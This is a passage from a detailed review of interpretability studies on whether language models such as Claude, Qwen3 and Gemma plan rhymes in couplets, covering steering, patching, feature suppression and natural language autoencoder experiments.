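|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | sing | none | kind | none |
| 1.7B | love | none | keep | none |
| 4B | doubt | none | reach | none |
| 8B | undo | vowel only | tread | vowel only |
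| 14B | fruit | strict | death | strict |
| 32B | undo | vowel only | death | strict |

The score doesn't measure how good a line is. The 32-billion-parameter model's "A love that time and distance can't undo" is better than its "Shadows conspire as the night takes its death", but only the second passes as a strict rhyme. The word "death" reads as if it was forced in at the end.

A dictionary also misses some valid rhymes, as Ma and Rui point out, and the gaps may affect some sounds more than others. A program that compares only the last word of each line would check "rabbit" against "it" in the carrot couplet and leave out "grab". The program also has to reject a second line that repeats the first line's last word, since a word always matches its own sound. Maar and colleagues avoided the dictionary by listing the words in each rhyme family, a set of words that all rhyme with one another.

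Both groups used new first lines written by language models, but the rhymes can still be old. One of Hanna and Ameisen's first lines has wind whispering "through the emerald trees", and two of the six Qwen3 models rhymed this with "breeze". Alexander Pope mocked that pair as predictable in 1711. A model that has learned such a pair has a default target word, which it can choose early or late in the line.

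### How often models rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen gave each Qwen3 model their 985 first lines, switched off its written reasoning, and asked for only the next line. They took the most likely token at every step, so each model wrote a single reply to each prompt. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a strict rhyme about 60 percent of the time, and about 80 percent when vowel-only rhymes also counted. Roughly a fifth of its lines therefore matched the vowel but not the consonants. The 8-billion-parameter model also passed 70 percent on the looser measure, and the smallest models failed more often. With 985 lines, the standard error on a rate of 60 percent is about 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error is not a serious problem.

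The looser measure is easier to pass by luck. The dictionary distinguishes 15 vowels, so two unrelated words would share one about 7 percent of the time if all vowels were equally common. They aren't, so the actual rate is higher, but still far below 80 percent. The many near misses may come from how the model stores sounds. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and a model that uses only the vowel feature would produce a vowel-only rhyme.

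Maar and colleagues compared 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models better than their base versions. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 8 billion. The Gemma tokenisers keep about 70 percent of the rhyming words whole, compared with 51 percent for Llama and Qwen. This might have given Gemma an advantage, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

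Maar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may strengthen planning. The rhyme rates alone aren't enough to show this, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to do what the prompt asks. Given the prompt "A rhyming couplet:", a base model may not try to rhyme.

A poor grasp of pronunciation can lower a model's rhyme rate, and repeated attempts can raise it. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhyme?*, asked models for rhymed poems in Greek, and fewer than 4 percent of the poems were valid. When the researchers added a program that checked the sounds and sent failures back, the share rose to 73.1 percent. The checker did not change how far ahead the models could look within a single pass.

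### Hiding the first line

Maar and colleagues measure how well a lead-in suits its rhyme with a test they call regeneration, which applies the hidden-constraint control to couplets. They take a couplet that the model has completed, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model write that last word again. They then count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family. If the line originally ended in "night", "light" also counts.

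The researchers used ten rhyme families, including "-ight", "-oat" and "-ip", with 20 test lines for each. Each model wrote 50 second lines per first line, for 1,000 couplets per family and 10,000 in total. They regenerated the last word of every couplet, whether or not it had rhymed, which avoided the bias of keeping only the successes. However, the 50 second lines for one first line share a subject, so the 200 first lines are a better guide to the effective sample size than the 10,000 couplets.

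They estimate chance by averaging the rates at which the regenerated words fall into each of the other nine families. All 23 models scored above chance, and regeneration rates, like rhyme rates, tended to rise with model size and instruction tuning.

The chance level is fair for a model's overall score but can mislead for a single family. An invented example with three families shows how. Each row gives the results for lines written after one kind of first line.

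| Lines written to rhyme on | New word in "-ight" | New word in "-oat" | New word in "-ip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ight" | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| "-oat" | 12% | 9% | 1% |
| "-ip" | 12% | 1% | 8% |

"Night" and "light" end many lines of verse whatever the rhyme, so "-ight" words turn up 12 percent of the time even in lines written for "-oat". The chance level for the first row, calculated from the other families in that row, is only 1 percent, so the 30 percent for "-ight" looks thirty times better than chance. It is only two and a half times the other entries in its column. For "-oat", comparing within the row understates the result, because 9 percent is barely above the row's average of 6.5 percent but nine times the 1 percent in the rest of its column. Over the whole table the two methods agree, because both compare the average of the three diagonal entries (about 16 percent) with the average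 of the other six (about 5 percent). The finding that every model beat chance therefore stands, but comparisons between rhyme families should be made within columns.

A rate above chance is also compatible with very different habits. Suppose that chance is 2 percent and a model scores 20 percent. It may have prepared slightly for the rhyme in every line. Or it may have prepared well in 23 percent of its lines, so that the rhyme returns 80 percent of the time, and ignored the rhyme in the rest:

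0.23 × 0.80 + 0.77 × 0.02 ≈ 0.20.

Regenerating each line many times would give a separate rate for every line and show which description is closer.

### Two first lines, two kinds of ending

Maar and colleagues explain the test with a line by Gemma 2 9B that follows a first line ending in "reddish brick": "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the first line and the last word gone, the model has to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it had shaped these words to reach "trick", an "-ick" word should come back more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. (The example is only an illustration, since "-ick" is not one of the ten families they scored.)

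This line looks improvised. "Enduring every" leads much more naturally to "storm" or "season" than to "trick", so the model would probably fail to restore the rhyme. Its other attempts at the same couplet are similar, and include "strong against the trick", "a steadfast trick", "impervious to trick" and "a testament to stick". They all begin with "And stood for", which makes sense for a house, and end with an "-ick" word that makes little sense. A model that had chosen "trick" before starting could have written about a burglar or a magician.

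The same model did much better with a first line about strong hearts that "sometimes softly weep". All five of its sample continuations end in "keep", and several rearrange the sentence to put that word last. One reads "While the bravest souls their hidden sorrows keep", where prose would normally have "the bravest souls keep their hidden sorrows". The model postponed the verb when it wrote "their" straight after "souls", with "hidden sorrows" still to come before "keep". Without the first line, "their hidden sorrows" still needs a verb such as "keep", "hide" or "bear", so there is a good chance the model would write "keep" again.

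The word order is evidence that the model looked ahead about three words, but not necessarily to "keep". Verse often puts the verb last, so the model may have arranged the line to end on some verb and chosen "keep" only when it got there. The word order also doesn't show anything about the model's state at the start of the line, four words before "their".

### Waiting for a rhyme

An improviser that writes until a rhyme fits can also pass the regeneration test. Suppose that an "-ight" word has a 2 percent chance of coming next at most points in a line, but a 30 percent chance after "in the" or "by the pale moon". If the improviser ends its line only at one of these places, it will produce an "-ight" word again 30 percent of the time when the tester hides the first line. It does so even though it wrote the lead-in without regard to the rhyme.

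Maar and colleagues saw some lines in which a suitable rhyme came before the line would naturally have ended. They discuss these as cases of a plan carried out early, but a model that improvises by taking the first chance to rhyme would produce them too. The "brick" couplets show that Gemma 2 9B doesn't always wait, since it ended on "a testament to stick".

For the same reason, the regeneration test can't measure a long lookahead distance. It removes only one word, so a lead-in can pass because of its last word or two. If "in the" is enough for the model to produce "night" again, the model may have started preparing for that word only two words before the end, or may not have prepared at all.

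### Separating the explanations

A lead-in may suit its rhyme because the model chose the rhyme word before starting the line, because it narrowed its choice as it wrote, or because a theme influenced both the lead-in and the rhyme. Theme is a particular problem here because the score accepts any word in the rhyme family. If the first line ends in "wing", the second is likely to be about flight, and a model that completes the second line without seeing the first might write "wing". That would count as a success, although the word came from the theme. The tester can remove this error by not counting the first line's last word.

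For the broader problem, the tester can change the first line's sound but keep its meaning, as with "grab it" and "eat it". The five pairs that Ma and Rui used for patching, including "fright" and "fear", "grief" and "pain", and "dark" and "night", also suit a text-only test. For "fright" and "fear", the tester collects second lines written after each version of the first line, hides the first lines, and compares how often each set leads to an "-ight" word. If the theme were responsible, the two rates would be the same. A difference would mean that the first line's sound had affected the lead-in or the place where the model stopped.

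To test whether the model simply writes until a rhyming word fits and then stops, the tester can compare the beginnings of second lines written after "fright" and after "fear". If it does, the lines should begin the same way in both cases, because the rhyme plays no part until a suitable place comes up. The tester compares the first three words of many second lines, then the first four, and so on. If the two sets differ from the start, something about the first line's ending influenced the model well before the rhyme. If they differ only near the end, the evidence supports the view that the rhyme narrowed the model's choices only late in the line.

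Near-synonyms differ slightly in meaning, so "fright" may lead to different openings from "fear" because it suggests something more sudden. A third version helps to estimate this effect. "Doom" and "gloom" differ slightly in meaning but rhyme, while "doom" and "dread" differ in both meaning and sound. If the openings differ no more between "doom" and "dread" than between "doom" and "gloom", the wording is enough to explain the difference. The comparison needs several sets of words and many samples for each, because a rhyme probably has only a small effect on the first three words of a line. Even if the test finds no effect, the model could still have chosen its rhyme early, since it can choose "night" at the line break and begin with "and", which suits almost any ending.

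Even a clear difference in the openings wouldn't show whether the model had chosen a word or only a sound. Repeated samples can partly settle this, as with the acrostics. If the second lines after "fright" end in "night", "light" and "sight", the model had not fixed the word at the line break. But when every second line ends in "keep", as in the samples after "weep", the model may have chosen the word at the line break, or "keep" may be the "-eep" word that fits most easily into whatever it has written.

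## Changing the planned rhyme inside Claude

Changing a model's internal state at the line break can help show whether it chose its rhyme there or only when it reached the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line about the carrot, and the model wrote the "starving rabbit" line when it took the most likely token at each step.

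### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The researchers first had to find which parts of Claude's internal state contributed to the rhyme. They built a replacement model that swapped the MLP neurons for 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder. They calculated how much each active feature had contributed to the output "rabbit", then what had contributed to those features, and so on back to the prompt. If the model had improvised the rhyme, they would have expected separate paths for sound and meaning that joined only at the last word.

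An important part of the path to "rabbit" ran through the newline position. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Those fed features at the final position that promote the output "rabbit". Other features promoted words containing "ab", the sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The "rabbit" features also respond when the word appears in the input, so they don't seem to be specific to planning.

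This tracing gives only a hypothesis. It also can't show why later positions read from the newline, because the replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

### Changing the last word

Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing these features at the newline position in Claude itself. They suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength, usually −10, and injected one by setting it to a high positive value. In some experiments, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and measured what came next. In others, they let the model write the whole second line and estimated from 500 samples how often each last word occurred. The table gives their most common results.

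| Change at the newline | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
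| Suppress the "it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The experiments with a fixed lead-in are evidence of forward planning. The visible text up to and including "starving" was identical each time, so its theme and wording can't explain why the endings differed. A test that uses only the text can't rule out those explanations, because it can change the model's preparation only by changing the words. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model nearly always wrote "habit", although "a starving habit" makes little sense.

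Suppressing the sound features is a more direct test of improvisation. A model that improvises could still use the earlier words "grab it" to find a rhyme when it reaches the last position. Those words were still in the prompt, yet the model now favoured "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the sentence but don't rhyme, so it seems to have depended on the newline position for the rhyme. However, setting a feature to −10 times its normal strength does more than remove it. The change may have pushed the model away from words with that sound, including any it would otherwise have found using "grab it".

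### Changing the words before the rhyme

To test whether the plan also shaped the words before the rhyme, the researchers traced the word "like" as well. The same "rabbit" features at the newline contributed by activating features for comparisons that end in a noun. The researchers then kept only "His hunger was" of the second line and suppressed "rabbit". The model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". This is evidence of backward planning, because the words before the rhyme changed to suit a different ending even though the first line and its theme stayed the same.

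In the "green" injection, too, being able to prepare for the word probably helped the model. When the lead-in was fixed, the three most common endings with "green" added up to 41 percent, and two of them needed an extra word to make it fit, as in "like a starving gremlin green". When the model could write the whole line, 73 percent of its lines ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers used different injection strengths in the two experiments.

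In one sample line written with the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it", so it could still write about a rabbit even though it hardly ever ended on the word. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the features represent the poem's subject and not its ending, and that suppressing them changes the lead-in only by changing the subject. Injection has a less specific effect. Some of the lines after the "green" injection have the word in the middle, as in "debating whether it was green or red", which suggests that the injected feature also affected the topic.

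### A shortlist of endings

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline position, and lines written without intervention ended sometimes on one word and sometimes on the other. The state at the newline is therefore better described as a shortlist than a fixed choice, and the model chose from it while writing the line. The probability of "rabbit" had risen from 22 to 81 percent by the time the text reached "His hunger was like a starving".

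Each word on the shortlist can still shape the line. "Rabbit" raises the probability of "like a", and "habit" raises that of "a powerful". Once the model has sampled one of these phrases, the matching ending becomes much more likely. This is a weaker commitment than choosing "rabbit" at the line break and writing towards it.

"Rabbit" and "habit" aren't the only candidate endings either. A third of the undisturbed lines ended in "it", often after a verb that rhymes with "grab", as in "he was gonna stab it". Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" barely changed this share, so these lines must depend on something else. When the model wrote the whole line with only "rabbit" suppressed, the share ending in "it" rose, while the share ending in "habit" fell from 34 to 26 percent. With 500 samples per condition, a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. This complicates the best-known result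 of the experiment, which Anthropic describes as the model writing a new line that ends in "habit" once "rabbit" is suppressed. That description is true of the continuation of "His hunger was", but it doesn't match the change in whole lines.

### Other poems and other positions

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" as the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended on the injected word in 70 percent of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, that is 35 of 50 attempts, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so an ordinary search for a rhyme can't explain these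 endings.

The 70 percent figure measures only the last word, and some of the published examples lead up to that word more naturally than others. "A lone white rabbit" reads naturally, but a poem about a bot named Claude continues "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" looks tacked on. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

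The figure also doesn't show how often Claude plans its own rhymes, because the researchers supplied the word. When they looked for planned-word features that the model had activated on its own, they found them in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They present the poems as specific examples and make no general claim about how Claude writes verse.

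Lindsey and colleagues used the carrot couplet to test whether the position of the change matters. At one token at a time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and measured the probability of "green" as the last word. The change had an effect only at the newline. If the injection simply made "green" more likely everywhere, it should also have worked at tokens closer to the end of the line. This is the best evidence that the newline has a special role, but it comes from one poem and one injected word. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, points out that Lindsey and colleagues give no success rate for this test across poems and that outsiders can't inspect Claude to repeat it. In two small open models, he found that changes at the newline had no effect.

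### Turning the internal state into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method that doesn't require a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to work as a pair. The first, the verbaliser, receives the internal state from a single token and writes a description of it in English. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original state. Training minimises the average of

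‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the state, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average state and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

At the newline after "grab it", the verbaliser's description of Opus 4.6's state mentions "rabbit" repeatedly and also mentions "habit". It includes possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The researchers take this to suggest that the model represents a plan to end on "rabbit".

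The description alone is weak evidence, because the verbaliser is a capable language model that can make its own guesses. If the state contained only "a children's rhyme about grabbing a carrot", the verbaliser could have added the rabbit itself. Its early training may encourage such guesses. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to imitate another Claude model's summaries of what a language model would be "thinking about" in order to predict the next words. It therefore learned to describe likely continuations from the start.

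Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 completed the couplet from memory. Its line was identical to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which Lindsey and colleagues had published in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

### Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the information in the description affects the rhyme. They edited the description by hand, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into internal states, and the difference between these gave a steering direction, Δ. They then replaced the model's state *h* at the newline with

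*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the state. From α = 0.5 upwards, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that a change at the newline can alter the ending in Opus 4.6 too. But both new words appeared in the edited description, and the researchers acknowledge that the steering may have made "mouse" more likely in general. They steered only at the newline, so the result doesn't show that this position matters more than others. The result is also weaker evidence of backward planning than the earlier experiment, because "His hunger was like a" stayed the same in their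 main example and only the adjective changed.

The researchers also replaced the whole state at the newline with the one reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original size. In Opus 4.6, this had no effect. As with other failed patches, the relevant information may have been at several tokens. The model may also use it mainly at a different layer, in which case later tokens could have read "rabbit" from an earlier layer that the replacement didn't change, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. A second method therefore supports the original finding about the newline in Haiku, but the evidence that Opus 4.6 keeps its plan at the newline is weaker.

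### Invented details

Some statements in the descriptions are also false. The description for the carrot couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", but the prompt contains nothing like this. Others refer to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which doesn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate on ordinary text, and that this rate stayed about the same throughout training.

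This is partly because training rewards a description that lets the reconstructor recover the state, whether or not each statement in it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent experiment by Chalnev with a similar pair of models. The descriptions identified the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes classified the same states more accurately than the model that wrote the descriptions. A description can therefore identify a state without reliably describing what it contains.

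Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and checking important findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about the text were true more often than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. "Rabbit" looks reliable by these standards, since it fits the theme and appears throughout the description. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's plans. In a poem about a carrot, a verbaliser that gets the theme right may mention a rabbit whether or not the model has planned to end on "rabbit".

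Combining the two methods would give a better check. If researchers injected "green" at the newline and the description changed from "rabbit" to "green", the verbaliser would have to be getting "green" from the state, because nothing in the carrot line suggests that word.

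## Why studies of open models disagree about rhyme planning

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internals, so they have looked for rhyme planning in models that anyone can download. Five studies reached conclusions that seem to contradict one another, sometimes about the same model. Maar and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 plans its rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen report that the model seldom prepares the words that come before the rhyme, and Ma and Rui find that changing its internal state at the newline has little effect on the rhyme.

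All three studies tested this model, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers also changed different parts of the model's internal state and counted different results as planning.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What they counted as planning | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, one couplet | Features that promote a later word | Suppressing the features removes that word and changes the words before it | Improvisation |
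| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | The state at the first line's last word or at the newline | The rhyme changes and the lead-in suits the new rhyme | Planning in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | The rhyme changes and the new lead-in suits it better than the old one | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
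| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | The state at the first line's last word or at the newline | The rhyme changes when the newline state changes | Only Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features at each position and, in Gemma 2 2B, the whole newline state | The rhyme changes when the newline state changes | No planning found |

### Changing the last word of the first line

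The results agree most on what happens at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards a different rhyme at that word. Nearly all then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering.

Hanna and Ameisen used features instead. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models then ended on the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Ma and Rui replaced the whole state at the last word, in all layers, with the state from a prompt that ended on another word. This redirected the rhyme in 53 percent of samples from the 8-billion model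 and 63 percent from the 14-billion model.

The main dispute is about what these results mean, because the first line's last word already carries the sound that the second line has to match. One of Ma and Rui's prompts ends its first line with "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from an otherwise identical prompt, and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Editing the prompt to say "fear" could have had the same effect. A model that improvises would also switch rhymes, because it would choose its rhyme at the end of the second line using the state at the first line's last word, which now comes from "fear". The researchers may therefore have changed the sound that the second line has to match rather than a plan.

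The layers at which the change works support this reading. Each layer adds something to the state, so in the early layers the state at a word still mostly represents the word itself, and patching it there is close to swapping the word in the prompt. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers. Ma and Rui give five examples of successful patches at the last word, and four of them come from the first three layers.

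The objection also shows that defining forward planning as an early internal representation that causes a later word is too broad. The state at "fright" meets that definition because it causes "night", but the state at any prompt word that affects a later answer meets it too. To be evidence of planning, the state should either contain something the prompt didn't supply, such as a choice of "night" over "light", or shape the words before the rhyme.

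### Whether the new lead-in suits the new rhyme

Maar and colleagues can reply that steering changes the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B without steering continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", in which "bathed in a golden" sets up "light".

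To measure this over many couplets, they applied their regeneration test to the steered lines, hiding the first line and having the model produce the last word again. The model produced the new rhyme from lead-ins written under steering about as often as it produced the ordinary rhyme from ordinary lead-ins.

This result weakens the objection that a shared theme explains both the lead-in and the rhyme, because the visible first line stayed the same. The steering direction averages 85 lines for each rhyme, so it should carry little of any one line's subject, although lines that rhyme on "-ight" probably mention night and light more often than other lines do.

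Steering doesn't answer the objection about the request. If steering makes the model behave as though the first line ended in "-ight", its lead-ins should suit "-ight" rhymes as well as they usually suit other rhymes. The steered lines therefore confirm the unsteered test's finding that lead-ins suit their rhymes better than chance. They also leave open the same alternative explanation, that the model keeps writing until a rhyme fits.

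Hanna and Ameisen compared the original second line with the one written under steering. They removed the last word from each and had the steered model complete both lead-ins. In the Gemma example, this would mean steering the model towards "-ight" and asking it to finish "Soaring above where true joy will" and "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If the second lead-in suits "-ight" better, the model should produce an "-ight" word more often after it.

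The steered Qwen3 models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either lead-in. When the researchers switched off the steering and gave the models the new lead-in, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so the new lead-in did little to make them produce the new rhyme.

Steering did change those words. The researchers counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before they diverged. Steered lines diverged sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest models. However, multiplying features by seven could change the wording without making it more suitable for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger models plan forward but show no strong backward planning, although the results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models lean slightly towards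 it.

The swap is the better test of strong preparation because it compares two lead-ins under the same conditions. Lead-ins built around the new rhyme should have raised the success rate, which had plenty of room to rise because the steered models missed the new rhyme more than half the time. But the swap is a poor test of weak preparation, because the steering stayed on and gave the model the new rhyme directly, so it needed less help from the lead-in. The regeneration test can detect smaller effects because it removes both the first line and the steering.

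Both results can therefore be right if lead-ins slightly favour their rhymes but the models seldom write them to fit a particular rhyme. Differences in method may also contribute. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search missed some rhyme features, so part of the original rhyme probably stayed active during steering. Repeating the swap with the first line hidden, on a model that both groups tested, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

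### Looking back near the end of the line

How these models find their rhymes may explain why their lead-ins adapt so little. Hanna and Ameisen traced up to 100 successful couplets for each model. In the larger Qwen3 models, the rhyme has little influence on the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme features from there into the second line.

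The researchers tested this account by changing the features that respond to an approaching line ending. When they set these features to −5 times their normal value, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20 percent of the time, although every couplet in the sample had rhymed before the change. When they multiplied the features by five near the start of the line, the rhyme came more than two words early. Some lines then rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

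Maar and colleagues found a similar process in Gemma 2 9B and traced it to two attention heads. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which selects earlier positions to read from. These two read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected the next word only towards the end of the line. In four couplets, at points where steering changed the wording, the researchers copied only the outputs of these two heads from the steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the steering's effect on the choice of the next token.

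In one of these couplets, the one about the brick house, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". The rhyme affected the wording before the last word, which pure improvisation can't explain. But the model could have written "And stood for years, enduring" without preparing for the rhyme. Looking up the rhyme only at that point would fall between improvising at the last word and committing to a word at the line break.

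### What an effect at the newline adds

The newline is a better place to test for rhyme planning than the last word of a line, because a newline has no sound of its own. If changing the model's internal state at the newline changes the rhyme, the model must have moved some information about the rhyme to that position and used it.

Ma and Rui patched the newline using five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples per pair. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline at the best single layer redirected the rhyme in 63 percent of samples, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48 to 78. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply and patching the newline began to have an effect. In the other 13 models, even patching the newline in all layers at once redirected at most 7 percent of samples. Probes could read the rhyme from the newline in several of those models, including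 the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but the models hardly used that information.

They traced the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost entirely to the last word. To isolate this route, they ran the model with only the last word's state replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted only those outputs into an unmodified run. The rhyme changed in 57 percent of samples, which is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. Randomly chosen heads and the MLPs at the newline had no effect.

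This is good evidence that the model copies the rhyme to the newline and uses it from there, but weaker evidence of a plan. The rhyme information comes from the last word of the first line, so the newline may hold only a copy of the request, such as "rhyme with 'fright'", with no particular word chosen. The experiment also can't show much about the lead-in, because the prompts supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers scored only the rhyme. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally uses the newline state or whether that state affects the output only when someone replaces it.

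Changing the target word while keeping the rhyme sound the same would distinguish a planned word from a copied request for that sound. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light", steering at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Because both words rhyme with "tight", a change in the requested sound can't explain the shift. The larger model's result is the best evidence in the five studies that an open model represents more than a rhyme sound at the newline. However, it comes from a single prompt. The researchers also computed the steering direction from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", so the direction could have represented a topic, such as darkness, instead of a chosen word.

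Ma and Rui describe the change around layer 30 as a handoff from the last word to the newline, but another experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that the last word stays in use. They blocked later positions in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, the last word or both. With either one blocked, the model still rhymed and wrote suitable lead-ins, though its regeneration score was highest with neither blocked. Only blocking both seriously harmed its rhyming. The model can therefore use either position, so an intervention at one can miss information held at the other.

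### Small models and a corrected replication

Jacopin looked for a newline effect in four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. His most direct experiment, published in September 2026, used activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. He replaced the model's entire state at the line break after the third line, in every layer, with the state from the other poem, and the model then wrote the fourth line.

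With the newline patched, Gemma 2 2B ended the line on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a redirection rate of about 1.4 percent. Without patching, only 28 percent of the model's lines matched their own poem's rhyme. If patching had fully switched the requested rhyme to the other poem's, that rhyme should have appeared in about 28 percent of lines.

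The two newline states differed, so the newline contained some information about the third line's last word, as it did in the models that Ma and Rui probed, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. Jacopin did not patch the last word's state as a control, which would have shown whether the same method could change the rhyme from there. Ma and Rui's results partly fill this gap. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, replacing the last word's state redirected 78 percent of samples, while replacing the newline's state redirected none.

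Jacopin also injected features at the line break. When he injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B and suppressed the features for the original rhyme, the model began the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme was unaffected, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the poem's "about". He had selected features by the words they promote as output, so the injected feature seems to have made the model write "around" immediately rather than end the line on it. Lindsey and colleagues found their features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin's failure to change the rhyme therefore doesn't rule out a plan represented by other features, so the patching result matters more.

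These experiments correct an earlier claim of Jacopin's. In April 2026, he reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that he had replicated the Claude finding on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, changing the features had a large effect at only one position. For one poem in Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent. But that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. The model had no lead-in left to write, so the experiment could not show that it had planned one.

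In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction to the paper, stating that the newline is inert in these models and that the result confirms only that the effect is confined to one position. The September paper contains the experiments behind the correction. The April claim should therefore not count as a replication of planning at the newline. Jacopin treats the newer results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it, because his models are much smaller than Claude.

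### A stricter test for one word

Nainani and colleagues set two criteria for planning, both of which concern a particular word. The first, future-token encoding, requires a feature at an early position that promotes the later word. They check this by comparing the feature's output direction with every token in the vocabulary and seeing whether the word is among the closest matches. The second, precursor influence, requires that suppressing the feature has three effects:

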